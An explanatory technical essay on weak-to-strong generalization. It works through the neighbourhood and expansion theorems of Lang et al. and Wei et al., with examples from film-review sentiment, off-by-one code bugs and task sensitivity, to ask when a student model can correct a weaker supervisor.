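# Which neighbourhoods could let a model correct its supervisor on code correctness and truthfulness?

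## What is a neighbourhood, and why might it help a student outdo its supervisor?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model, the student, learns from the labels of a less accurate source, the supervisor, and ends up more accurate than the supervisor. The supervisor may be a person, a smaller model or a simple rule. The student has normally been pretrained on a large body of text or images, and it uses the supervisor's labels to learn one particular task, such as telling correct programs from faulty ones. The supervisor's labels are called pseudolabels. Each input also has a true label, which may differ from the pseudolabel and which the student is never given in training.

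Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained small language models on true labels, used them to label new examples, and then trained much larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches with true labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap.

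Later work has not closed the gap in general, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes it as persistent. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then disappeared in production.

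It is puzzling that a student can outdo its supervisor, because training rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. A sufficiently powerful student ought to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that scores 60%, learns from a supervisor that scores 70%, and then reaches 75%.

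### One film review and its paraphrases

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can outdo its supervisor. In pseudolabel correction, the student gives the right answer on examples the supervisor labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

The supervisor in their running example is a very crude rule for classifying film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it gives no label. One reviewer disliked the film and found watching it "an incredible burden", so the rule wrongly labels the review positive. If the phrase were "a horrible burden", the rule would correctly label the review negative. If the adjective were deleted, the rule would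 give no label.

Suppose a student treats the three versions alike because they mean nearly the same thing. To copy the rule's mistake on "an incredible burden", it must also call "a horrible burden" positive, which contradicts the rule. The student also gives the version with no adjective whichever label it picks for the other two, which is how coverage expansion happens.

If one review has the true label and one has the wrong label, either label fits the pseudolabels equally well, so the proportions matter. Suppose a hundred negative reviews fall into ten groups of ten paraphrases, the rule mislabels one review in each group, and the student has to give each group a single label. If the student calls a group negative, it disagrees with the rule on one review. If it calls the group positive, it disagrees on nine. The student that best fits the pseudolabels therefore calls every group negative.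 It agrees with the rule on 90 reviews and is right on all 100.

Put the same ten mistakes into one group and the outcome changes completely. The student can call that group positive, match every pseudolabel, and be right on exactly as many reviews as the rule, namely 90. The supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases. What differs is whether the mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours. (*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about choosing among several supervisors: their value to a student depends on which part of their error the student takes over.)

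Real reviews don't fall into clear groups, and real students are only roughly consistent. Lang and colleagues tested the rule on IMDb film reviews, where it labels only 6% of the texts. They compared two students. One is given only which words a review contains. The other is a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector reflecting its meaning. The table gives their accuracy on test reviews.

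| Reviews | Rule | Student that sees only words | Student using SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by the rule | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, no label from the rule | none | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Positive, no label from the rule | none | 0.0% | 74.9% |

The word-based student matches the rule's accuracy where the rule applies, and calls everything else negative. It can put all its weight on the two words, and nothing makes it treat "incredible burden" and "horrible burden" alike. The SentenceBERT student removes more than half of the rule's errors on negative reviews. Its gain on positive reviews is two points, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across five training runs, so I would not count it as correction, even though the researchers built this example to show the effect.

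There are other explanations of weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by what they assume about the student: greater capacity than the supervisor, heavier or differently structured regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions), or training that stops before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* explains it by complementary knowledge, things the student knows and the supervisor doesn't. The neighbourhood account is compatible with much of this, because Lang and colleagues intend their conditions to capture whatever keeps the student from fitting the supervisor exactly, whether that is the kind of student or how it is trained.

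### What counts as a neighbour

A neighbourhood assigns to each input a set of other inputs. The only condition is symmetry, which means that if a is a neighbour of b, then b is a neighbour of a. The definition doesn't require a measure of distance, and satisfying it doesn't guarantee that a neighbourhood will be useful.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier version of the idea, for models that train on the predictions of previous models. Its neighbourhoods are based on data augmentation, which means altering an input in ways that should not matter. Each input has a set containing every point very close to some permitted alteration of it, and two inputs are neighbours when their sets overlap. This definition makes the relation symmetric even when the alteration cannot be reversed, as with cropping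 a photograph.

For code and factual claims there are several candidates:

- Augmentations link a picture to cropped or recoloured copies of itself, and a text to lightly edited copies.
- Paraphrases link sentences that express the same content in different words.
- A representation ball links an input to all inputs whose vectors, as a pretrained model computes them, lie within a fixed distance of its own.
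- Program rewrites link a function to versions with, say, renamed variables or a restructured loop, which behave identically on every input.
- Shared test behaviour links programs that return the same outputs on a chosen set of test inputs, however different their code looks.
- Logical relations link claims whose truth values constrain one another, as a claim and its negation do.

Logical relations do not fit the definition. A claim and its negation have opposite true labels, so a student that gave both the same label would be wrong about one of them. Entailment runs in only one direction. "Rex is a spaniel" entails "Rex is a dog", but the reverse is not true. To use these relations, we have to extend the definition so that each link also records how the two labels should be related.

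### What "superhuman" means here

In what follows, "superhuman" means only that the supervisor errs systematically on some kind of input that the student could in principle judge correctly. Because these mistakes recur, they are much harder to remove than random ones. The problem can arise in less extreme cases than the one Burns and colleagues use to motivate their experiments, in which a model writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any person could reliably judge.

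A supervisor's random errors are easy to correct. If a quarter of its labels are wrong at random, taking the majority of fifteen independent labels for each input brings the error rate below 2%. When the errors are systematic, more labels only make the wrong answer look better supported. A code reviewer who always overlooks off-by-one errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early, will approve the same faulty function all fifteen times. A rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will mark that claim true every time, and because the misconception is common, a panel of raters may well do the same.

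The theory of Lang and colleagues suits this situation because they treat the supervisor as a fixed function of the input, so an input that gets the wrong label gets it every time. Unlike most work on noisy labels, their analysis does not assume that a random process corrupts the labels.

Experiments confirm that the kind of error matters. Burns and colleagues took a pretrained model's vectors for a set of science questions and built supervisors that could use only some of each vector's components, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with random ones at the same overall accuracy, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying it trivial.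 The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

These errors are artificial, and none of them is a human blind spot. But a student can correct even a systematic error. The film rule mislabels "an incredible burden" every time, and the student can correct it because a small change of wording produces a review that the rule labels correctly. In the code example, renaming every variable in the faulty function leaves the off-by-one error in place, and the reviewer presumably still misses it. The student then has a whole group of wrongly labelled neighbours, as in the second case with the hundred reviews, and can copy the mistake without penalty.

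### What a neighbourhood has to do

Three demands follow for any candidate:

1. It must preserve the true label, at least almost always, so that neighbours deserve the same answer.
2. The student must be stable on it, giving an input the same label as all or nearly all of its neighbours.
3. It must link wrongly labelled examples to rightly labelled ones, and to enough of them to outweigh the errors.

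Wei and colleagues have counterparts to all three. Their separation condition requires that few neighbouring pairs come from different classes, a training term pushes the model towards consistent predictions, and expansion requires every small set of examples within a class to have a larger neighbourhood. The next section gives the formal versions. Lang and colleagues relax the requirement on the student, which only has to agree with most neighbours on most inputs.

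The film example had a lot of help in meeting these demands. To measure how well the reviews were linked, Lang and colleagues generated paraphrases and used a classifier trained on true labels to discard any that changed the sentiment. They also told GPT-4 to work the opposite keyword into the paraphrase, which requires knowing exactly what makes the rule fail. This is a reasonable way to test a theory, but if nobody could identify the supervisor's errors, there would be no true labels to train the classifier on, and nobody would know which keyword to swap.

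Stability alone may not help much either. Burns and colleagues had the student model rephrase its training inputs and penalized it for answering the original and rephrased versions differently. This brought no improvement on the language tasks they selected. They call these experiments preliminary and did not tune the method carefully, so the result is weak evidence against using paraphrases. The supervisor's mistakes could have carried over to the rephrased inputs, or the student could already have been consistent, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

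The harder problem is that preserving labels conflicts with linking errors to correct answers. If each input is its own only neighbour, the true label is perfectly preserved and every student is perfectly stable, but no mistake is linked to any other example, so the student can copy every mistake. If every input is a neighbour of every other, each mistake has all the correctly labelled examples as neighbours, but a stable student has to give every input the same label, whether the program is correct or faulty.

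A useful neighbourhood lies between these extremes. Wei and colleagues point out that adding augmentations enlarges neighbourhoods and so improves expansion, but widening a neighbourhood also risks including examples with a different true label. Pictures leave a good deal of room for widening, since a cropped and recoloured dog is usually still a dog. The code reviewer may have much less. If only renamed copies count as neighbours, the label stays the same, but the reviewer probably misses the bug in all of them. If functions that differ by a character or two also count, the reviewer will be right about some of the neighbours, but one of those is the repaired function, whose true label is the opposite.

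## How does expansion turn local agreement into corrected labels?

Expansion measures how well a neighbourhood links the examples a supervisor labels wrongly to the ones it labels correctly. Lang and colleagues use it to prove an upper bound on the student's error rate. If the links are plentiful, and the student labels neighbours alike and fits the pseudolabels reasonably well, the bound falls below the supervisor's error rate, so the student must have corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes.

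### Definitions

The analysis takes one true class at a time, such as all the reviews that really are negative or all the programs that really contain a bug, and covers only the examples in it that have a pseudolabel. An example is good if its pseudolabel is right and bad otherwise, so a buggy program that the reviewer rejected is a good example because its label is right. The supervisor's error rate on the class, α, is the proportion of these examples that are bad. The theorem assumes that α is strictly between 0 and 1/2.

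A student is η-robust at an example if it gives a random neighbour of that example a different label with probability at most η. When η is zero, the student must give every neighbour the same label. Three proportions of the class then describe the student:

- d is the disagreement, the proportion of examples on which the student's label differs from the pseudolabel. Training pushes it down.
- e is the error, the proportion on which the student's label differs from the true label.
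- n is the proportion of examples at which the student is not η-robust.

To define expansion, take a set U of good examples and find every bad example that has a neighbour in U. The class has (c, q)-expansion from good to bad if, for every U that contains more than a proportion q of the good examples,

share of bad examples with a neighbour in U > c × share of good examples in U.

If c is 0.5, for instance, any set containing 80% of the good examples must have neighbours among more than 40% of the bad ones. The threshold q exempts small sets from this requirement. The value of c cannot exceed 1, because the full set of good examples can have neighbours among at most all of the bad ones.

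The inequality has to hold only for sets U that some student of the kind under study could produce. Each such set consists of the good examples that one such student labels correctly and robustly. The value of c therefore depends on the student and the supervisor as well as on the neighbourhood, so a list of paraphrases or program rewrites isn't enough to determine it.

### The counting argument

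Suppose there are two possible labels. Let b be the proportion of bad examples that the student gets right, and let g be the good examples that it gets wrong, as a proportion of the whole class. The student disagrees with the supervisor when it is wrong on a good example or right on a bad one. It makes an error when it is wrong on either kind. So

d = g + αb

e = g + α(1 − b)

and subtracting one from the other gives

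e = d + α − 2αb.

This equation is exact and assumes nothing about neighbourhoods. If we know only that b is at least zero, it gives the trivial bound e ≤ d + α, which says that the student's error is at most its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error. This bound is never below α, so it can't show that the student corrects the supervisor. To get a bound below α, we have to show that b is large.

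Expansion supplies this step. Assume for now that the student is perfectly robust, and consider the good examples it gets right. If they make up more than a proportion q of all good examples, they have neighbours among a share of the bad examples that is at least c times as large. The student gives each of these bad examples the same label as a neighbour that belongs to the same true class and that it labels correctly. It therefore labels the bad examples correctly too, and

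b ≥ c × share of good examples the student gets right.

It is convenient to restate this in terms of the student's accuracy on the whole class, which is 1 − e. Setting c′ = c / (1 − α + cα), the inequality becomes b ≥ c′(1 − e). Putting this into the exact equation and solving for e gives

e ≤ (d + α − 2c′α) / (1 − 2c′α).

In the film example, the hundred negative reviews fall into ten groups with one mislabelled review in each, so α is 0.1. A student that is right on six groups is right on 60% of the correctly labelled reviews, and these have neighbours among 60% of the mislabelled ones. Both c and c′ are 1, so the ceiling on the student's error is (d − 0.1) / 0.8. If the student calls every group negative, it disagrees with the rule on ten reviews, so d is 0.1 and the ceiling is zero. If it gets one group wrong, it disagrees with the rule on the nine mislabelled reviews in the other groups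 and the nine correctly labelled reviews in this one. Then d is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.1, which equals the student's true error.

If all ten mistakes are in one group, no good review has a bad neighbour, so c and c′ are both zero and the formula reduces to the trivial bound d + α. A student that copies every pseudolabel has no disagreement and an error of 0.1, which equals the bound.

Expansion also makes it difficult for a model to copy its supervisor. An exact copy is wrong on every bad example. If the copy is robust at a good example, that example can have no bad neighbours, because the copy would have to give them the right label. So when c is above zero, an exact copy can be robust on at most a proportion q of the good examples.

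### The theorem and its conditions

Real students are not robust everywhere, and the full version of the bound, Theorem B.1 in the appendix of Lang and colleagues, adds a term for the proportion n:

e ≤ (d + α − 2c′α + 2c′αn) / (1 − 2c′α).

Two conditions must hold. First, the good examples must expand to the bad ones with some c above zero, in a strengthened sense explained below. Second, the proportion of examples on which the student disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust must be at most 1 − q − α.

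The second condition excludes students that are consistent but badly wrong. A student that calls every negative review positive is perfectly robust, but it disagrees with the supervisor on a proportion 1 − α of the class. The condition also ensures that the good examples the student gets right are numerous enough to expand. (Lang and colleagues multiply by 1 − α at this step where they should divide, but the conclusion still holds for any q above zero.)

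Their main text gives a simpler and looser version, Theorem 4.1:

e ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αn / (1 − 2α).

This version requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α) and the proportion of examples with disagreement or non-robustness to be at most (1 − α + 3cα) / 4. When c and n are both zero, it also reduces to d + α.

An upper bound on the student's error that is below d + α is an improvement, but only a bound below α guarantees correction. For a fully robust student, rearranging Theorem B.1 shows that the bound is below α when d is less than 2c′α(1 − α). The student has to fit the pseudolabels closely enough to keep d below this limit, even though it cannot fit them perfectly.

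Suppose the supervisor and the student see different parts of each input, and the two parts are statistically independent within each true class. The supervisor's mistakes may be completely systematic given what it sees, but they look random to the student. If two inputs count as neighbours whenever the student sees the same thing in both, then c is 1, q is 0 and every student is perfectly robust. The ceiling becomes (d − α) / (1 − 2α), which Blum and Mitchell proved in 1998 for co-training, a method in which two models learn from separate views of the data. At the other extreme, c can be zero if the student can see exactly which features cause the supervisor's mistakes and no neighbourhood contains inputs that differ in those features.

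### When the student is only mostly consistent

If the tolerance η is above zero, the student's few permitted exceptions may be the links needed to correct the supervisor's mistakes. In the ten groups of ten, each good review has ten neighbours, counting itself, and only one of them is bad. A student with a tolerance of 10% can call the nine good reviews in each group negative and the bad one positive, so it can be η-robust at every good review and still copy every mistake.

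Lang and colleagues address this by requiring robust expansion. They weight each link by the product of the probabilities of the two examples it joins. Neighbours of a set U can be discarded if their links together carry at most a proportion η of the total weight attached to U. Whichever neighbours are discarded within that limit, the rest must still include more than c times as large a share of the bad examples. In the review example, c is 1 when η is 0, 0.5 when η is 5%, and 0 when η is 10%.

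Choosing a very small η doesn't solve the problem either, because it increases n, the fraction of non-robust examples. If the student gives a random neighbour a different label with average probability γ, then n can be as large as γ/η. For example, if γ is 1% and η is 5%, up to 20% of the examples can be non-robust. So if each correctly labelled example has only a few mislabelled neighbours among many, the student has to be very consistent before the theorem becomes useful.

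### Expansion from mistakes to correct labels

Wei and colleagues prove their result by following the links in the opposite direction, starting from the examples that both the student and the supervisor get wrong and asking how many correctly labelled neighbours these have. Their expansion factor is also written *c*, but it is a different quantity. Every set that makes up at most a proportion *a* of a class must have a neighbourhood that either is at least *c* times as probable as the set or covers the whole class.

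Their Theorem 4.3 states that

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × supervisor's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the proportion of examples for which some permitted alteration changes the true label (the next section works out how large μ can be before the guarantee disappears). The theorem requires the supervisor's error to be below 1/3 in every class, and it requires c to be above 3 for sets up to the size of the highest class error rate. At c = 3 the first multiplier is 1, so there would be no guaranteed improvement.

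Suppose that 10% of the pseudolabels are wrong, c is 5, μ is zero, and the student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the supervisor on 10% of examples, as a student that was always right would. Then the student cannot share the supervisor's mistakes on 4% of examples. If it did, those examples would have a neighbourhood covering at least 20% of all examples. At most 10% of all examples are mislabelled, so at least 10% would be in the neighbourhood and have the right pseudolabel. The student would get these wrong, because it treats them like their neighbours, and so would disagree with the supervisor on them. It would also disagree on the 6% that it corrects, bringing the total to at least 16%, which contradicts the assumed 10%.

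The contradiction disappears when the mistakes the student shares with the supervisor fall to 2.5% of examples. The student then corrects the supervisor's other mistakes, which are 7.5% of examples. These corrections account for three quarters of its disagreement with the supervisor, so new errors on correctly labelled examples can add at most 2.5%. The student's total error is therefore at most 5%, half the supervisor's.

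The improvement the theorem can guarantee also depends on the supervisor. The formula caps c at one divided by the supervisor's highest class error rate, so if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of some class, c is at most 5 and the guaranteed error is at best half the supervisor's. The theorem applies only to a student that minimizes a particular weighted combination of disagreement and inconsistency. The weights depend on c, so someone would have to know the expansion before training. In the bound of Lang and colleagues, c appears only in the result, not in the training objective.

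An expansion factor above 3 also tends to require wide neighbourhoods. Wei and colleagues show that, for data in bell-shaped clusters, neighbourhoods of a certain radius expand sets of up to half a class by a factor of 1.5. They have to triple the radius to reach a factor of 6, which then holds only for sets of up to 16% of a class.

### The supervisor has to be mostly right in every class

The limit of 1/2 on α applies to each true class separately, so a supervisor with a low overall error rate can still exceed it. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are buggy. The reviewer catches 40 of the buggy programs and never rejects a sound one. The overall error rate is 6%, but α on the buggy programs is 60%, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem of Wei and colleagues, which has a limit of 1/3, does not apply either.

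If this limit is broken, the student can end up less accurate than the reviewer. Imagine that the 100 buggy programs form ten groups of ten close variants, and that the reviewer catches four and passes six in each group. A student that has to give each group a single label disagrees with the reviewer on six programs if it calls the group buggy, and on four if it calls it sound. The best-fitting student therefore calls all 100 buggy programs sound. The programs have as many links to their neighbours as before, but making neighbours agree now replaces the reviewer's correct labels with wrong ones. The student's overall error is 10%, compared with the reviewer's 6%.

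Lang and colleagues allow any division of the examples that keeps the true label constant within each part, so we can divide the buggy programs further. Say that 50 of them crash and 50 contain off-by-one errors, and that the reviewer catches 38 of the first group and two of the second. The theorem can apply to the crashing programs, where the error rate is 24%, but not to the off-by-one errors on their own, where it is 96%. To cover the off-by-one errors, we would have to place them in a broader class of bugs that the reviewer mostly catches, and they would need neighbours among the bugs the reviewer catches. A later section considers whether rewriting programs can supply such neighbours or whether the reviewer makes the same mistake on every version.

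Letting the reviewer abstain can help in principle, though a reviewer who doesn't notice off-by-one errors has no reason to abstain on them. If the reviewer declined to judge 45 of the 60 buggy programs that slipped through, 55 would have a pseudolabel, 15 of them wrong, and α would fall to 27%. The student's error on the other 45 would then depend on coverage expansion, for which Lang and colleagues prove separate bounds. The simplest limits the student's error on unlabelled examples to at most n + max(q, d / (c(1 − α))), where c now measures expansion from unlabelled examples to good ones and n refers to the unlabelled examples.

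### How to measure expansion

Neighbouring pairs are very rare in ordinary data. Two people who review the same film independently will almost never write paraphrases of each other's text, so a sample of reviews may contain no links at all, even if the full range of possible reviews is densely linked. Lang and colleagues get around this with a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure that takes a bad example and produces one good neighbour for it. For a given set U of good examples, they estimate the expansion as

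share of bad examples whose oracle neighbour is in U ÷ share of good examples in U.

The estimate is conservative for any particular U, because a bad example may have neighbours in U that the oracle did not produce. The paper also proves that, with enough data, no set's estimate is much too high. A more complex student requires more data.

The theorem, though, requires the smallest ratio over all the relevant sets, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Checking every subset of the data is a coNP-complete problem, and computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. Lang and colleagues leave open whether it is easier to check only the sets that students can produce. In practice, they train five students, each on a different random 80% of the labelled reviews, compute the ratio for the set each student produces, and take the smallest of the five.

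Five students may well miss the worst set, so the search tends to overestimate c, while the oracle tends to underestimate it. The reported value is therefore not a guaranteed lower limit. Ignoring robustness, the ratio compares the student's accuracy on the oracle's rewrites of mislabelled reviews with its accuracy on correctly labelled reviews. Like the filtering of the paraphrases, this calculation needs true labels, so it cannot be used to certify a student where nobody has them.

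### The film reviews

Lang and colleagues applied this procedure to the "incredible"/"horrible" rule on IMDb, using linear classifiers on SentenceBERT vectors as students. A review's neighbours are the texts a pretrained paraphrase model can produce from it. For each mislabelled review, the oracle supplies the GPT-4 rewrite described earlier, which contains the opposite keyword and so gets the right label from the rule.

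The table compares the results with three ceilings. Lang and colleagues report the ceiling from Theorem B.1, and the other two follow from their measurements. The disagreement and the true error are each the worst value from the five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from good to bad, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Rule's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule, d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
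| Trivial ceiling, d + α | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Ceiling from Theorem 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Ceiling from Theorem B.1 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's true error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The published ceilings follow from Theorem B.1 if n is zero. For negative reviews, c′ is 0.862, and the ceiling is (0.12 + 0.11 − 0.190) / (1 − 0.190), or about 0.05. For positive reviews, c′ is 0.596, and the ceiling is (0.29 + 0.33 − 0.393) / (1 − 0.393), or about 0.37. Lang and colleagues confirm in their appendix that they ignored the non-robust proportion to focus on expansion. The ceilings therefore apply to an ideally consistent student and are not proven limits for the students they trained.

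For the negative reviews, the figures could be somewhat wrong and the ceiling would still be below the rule's error rate of 0.11. This holds if n is less than about 0.26 and the other figures are unchanged, or if n is zero and c is at least 0.59. A worse set that the five runs missed could still bring c below 0.59.

The positive reviews have no such margin. Guaranteed correction would require disagreement below 0.26, but the measured value is 0.29. They also barely satisfy the conditions of Theorem 4.1, which limit disagreement and non-robustness combined to 0.2905. In the worst run the student is slightly less accurate than the rule, although its average accuracy across the five runs in the earlier table is about two points higher.

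Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where correction occurs from cases where it doesn't. The result fits that claim, but it covers only two classes in one dataset. When a ceiling is above α, the theorem doesn't guarantee correction, though correction may still occur. Still, the ceilings are close to the measured errors, which is unusual for bounds of this kind and suggests that expansion captures something real about the example. For reviews the rule left unlabelled, the ceiling is looser for negative reviews (0.37 against a worst error of 0.16) than for positive ones (0.33 against 0.29).

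Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the opposite direction, from bad to good. Their restatement of Wei and colleagues' theorem requires this expansion to exceed α / (1 − α). It was 0.17 for negative reviews, above the required 0.12, but 0.32 for positive reviews, below the required 0.49, so the theorem does not apply to positive reviews. Their own bound requires only that c be above zero, which they count as an advantage. The advantage is slight here, because their bound does not guarantee any correction for positive reviews either.

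Sentiment suits the theory especially well because the evidence for it is usually spread over the whole text. The reviewer who found the film "an incredible burden" also wrote that they did not enjoy it at all, so the true label is clear whichever keyword a paraphrase uses. By contrast, the loop's limit may be the only evidence of an off-by-one error in a function.

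## What happens when a single detail decides the label?

A label discontinuity is a place where neighbouring inputs have different true labels. Suppose a function should add the whole numbers from 1 to n, and its loop runs while the counter i is at most n (`i <= n`). For n = 3 it returns 6. Deleting one character, to get `i < n`, makes the loop stop one step early, so the function incorrectly returns 3. Factual claims can be just as sensitive. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" is true, but changing the last digit makes it false. Both examples are minimal pairs, meaning two nearly identical inputs with different true labels.

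A minimal pair causes a discontinuity only if the chosen neighbourhood links its two members. The problem therefore arises when functions that differ by a character or two count as neighbours, but not when only renamed copies do.

### Counting the decisive details

Computer scientists have a standard way to count such details for Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one of two values. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is

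s(f, x) = the number of positions in x where flipping that one bit changes f(x).

Parity, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the answer. A string of 101 bits therefore has sensitivity 101. Majority, which records whether ones or zeros are more common, is much less sensitive. With 101 bits, a single flip can change the majority only when the count is 51 to 50. For about 84% of strings, no single flip changes it, and the average sensitivity is about 8.

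Suppose two strings are neighbours when they differ in one bit. If the label is the string's parity, every neighbour has the opposite true label, so a correct label has no way to spread. If the label is the majority bit, most strings have neighbours only in their own class.

The label of a film review is a bit like the majority function, because many words point the same way and changing one seldom matters. Code correctness is closer to a function that returns "correct" only if all of, say, 20 details are right. When all 20 are right, the sensitivity is 20, because any change breaks the program. When exactly one is wrong, the sensitivity is 1, because only one change repairs it. With two or more wrong, it is 0. Real code follows this pattern only loosely, since many edits are harmless and a bug can often be fixed in several ways. But there are still usually many single edits that would break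 a working program and few that would repair a faulty one.

### Which language tasks are sensitive?

Replacing one word at a time is a poor test for language, because words depend on one another and most random substitutions produce nonsense. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, therefore used block sensitivity. They divide a text into non-overlapping blocks of words, replace one block at a time with alternatives that plausibly fit the rest, and calculate the variance of the label, which is a score between −1 and 1. They then add up the variances for all the blocks and use the division that gives the largest total.

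In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the plausible replacements for "gorgeous" are all favourable, so that word alone contributes nothing. Replacing "funny" in "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior" can reverse the verdict, and the word contributes 0.58.

Hahn and colleagues compared the sensitivity of 15 tasks, using one pretrained language model to generate replacements and, for most tasks, another that was already good at the task to supply labels. Classifying reviews by sentiment and judging whether a sentence is subjective had low sensitivity. Working out a sentence's grammatical structure was more sensitive in some respects, such as how far a word is from the word it depends on. The three most sensitive tasks were deciding whether one text entails another, deciding whether two news sentences are paraphrases, and using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one entailment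 example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple supports the claim that he worked there. According to the models' output, a change in any of five separate places could break the entailment.

High scores might only have reflected unreliable models, so the researchers also asked people to label the altered texts. The human and automatic estimates correlated closely, at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for entailment. The 15 tasks included neither code correctness nor fact-checking. Entailment is the closest to fact-checking, since both compare a claim with evidence, and it scored near the top.

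A sensitive task isn't necessarily hard for a strong student. On more sensitive tasks, a model that averages word vectors tended to gain less over a trivial baseline (correlation −0.71), as did a recurrent network without pretraining (−0.82). RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, showed no such pattern. But RoBERTa learned from true labels. A student that has to correct its supervisor's label for an example relies on neighbouring examples for the right answer, and on a sensitive task more of those neighbours have a different correct label.

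### How many discontinuities can the guarantee survive?

Both theories of correction require the student to be stable across neighbourhoods, but at a discontinuity stability conflicts with accuracy. A perfectly accurate classifier gives the two loops different labels, so it is not robust there.

The bound of Wei and colleagues depends on the expansion factor c and on μ, the proportion of examples that some permitted alteration moves into another true class. It guarantees an improvement only if it is below the supervisor's error, which requires

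μ < (c − 3)/(2c) × supervisor's error.

This threshold follows from the published bound by arithmetic. If c is 5 and the supervisor is wrong on 10% of examples, μ must be below 2%, so fewer than 20 out of 1,000 programs can have a permitted alteration that changes whether they are correct. As c grows, the fraction (c − 3)/(2c) approaches one half but never reaches it, so μ must always be less than half the supervisor's error.

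The real limit is tighter because the theorem also caps c at one divided by the supervisor's highest error rate on any class. The table gives the value μ must stay below, assuming the supervisor is equally accurate on every class.

| Supervisor's error | c = 4 | c = 5 | Largest c the theorem can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.1% (c = 20) |
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% (c = 10) |
| 20% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% (c = 5) |
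| 30% | not available | not available | 1.5% (c = 3.3) |

μ must be below 1/24, or about 4.2%, whatever the supervisor's error rate and the amount of expansion. The limit reaches 1/24 when the supervisor is wrong on one example in six and c is 6.

Wei and colleagues expect μ to be small or negligible, which is reasonable for photographs. For code, μ depends on which alterations we permit. An example counts towards μ if a single permitted alteration changes its label, even if nobody would ever write the altered version. If we permit one-character edits, almost every working program has one that breaks it. So if half the programs work, μ is close to 50% or higher, more than ten times the most generous limit.

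The bound of Lang and colleagues allows a larger non-robust proportion, n. A perfect student disagrees with the supervisor exactly where the supervisor is wrong, so its disagreement d equals α, the supervisor's error rate on the class. With d = α, their tighter theorem guarantees correction if n is below 1 − α − 1/(2c′), where c′ is the rescaled expansion from the previous section. If α is 0.1 and expansion is perfect, up to 40% of the class can have neighbours with the opposite label. That is far more than 2%, but the guarantee still doesn't apply if nearly every program in the class has such a neighbour.

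### Rare neighbours

One reply is that most of these neighbours rarely occur. Lang and colleagues designed the average-case version of their theory with a similar idea in mind. It weights neighbours by probability and lets the student label a small share of them, up to η, differently from the original example. If faulty versions make up 2% of a working program's neighbourhood by probability, a perfect student labels that 2% differently from the program and still counts as robust as long as η is at least 2%.

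In the example of ten groups of ten reviews, the student could use this allowance on the tenth of links that should have corrected the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose we add some neighbours with the opposite true label and set η just high enough to allow for them. By arithmetic on the same bound, a perfect student keeps its guarantee only while these neighbours make up less than about 4.5% of each neighbourhood. They must be less than half as common as the neighbours that the supervisor mislabelled, so they have to be rare relative to the links that do the correcting, not just rare overall.

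A further difficulty, which seems more serious for code, is that neighbours with the opposite label can be rare around one program and common around another. Suppose that programmers write the loop correctly 95 times for every 5 times they write "less than" by mistake, and that these two versions are each other's only neighbours (each also counts itself). A perfect student's label for the correct version then differs from its labels on 5% of the neighbourhood, while its label for the faulty version differs on 95%. Adding renamed copies of both versions does not change these proportions. The theorem treats each true class separately, so the reply works for correct programs but fails for faulty ones, which are where a reviewer who misses off-by-one errors needs correcting.

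Researchers only partly know how rare such versions are in practice. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*. They made one small change to each program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal" or a plus with a minus, and kept only changes that left the program running but altered its output. They showed ten language models both versions, without mentioning the change, and asked each model to pick the one it was more confident about. For common list-processing functions, such as sorting and searching, the models picked the original between 79% and 99% of the time. For programs sampled at random from a small artificial language, they picked it about half the time.

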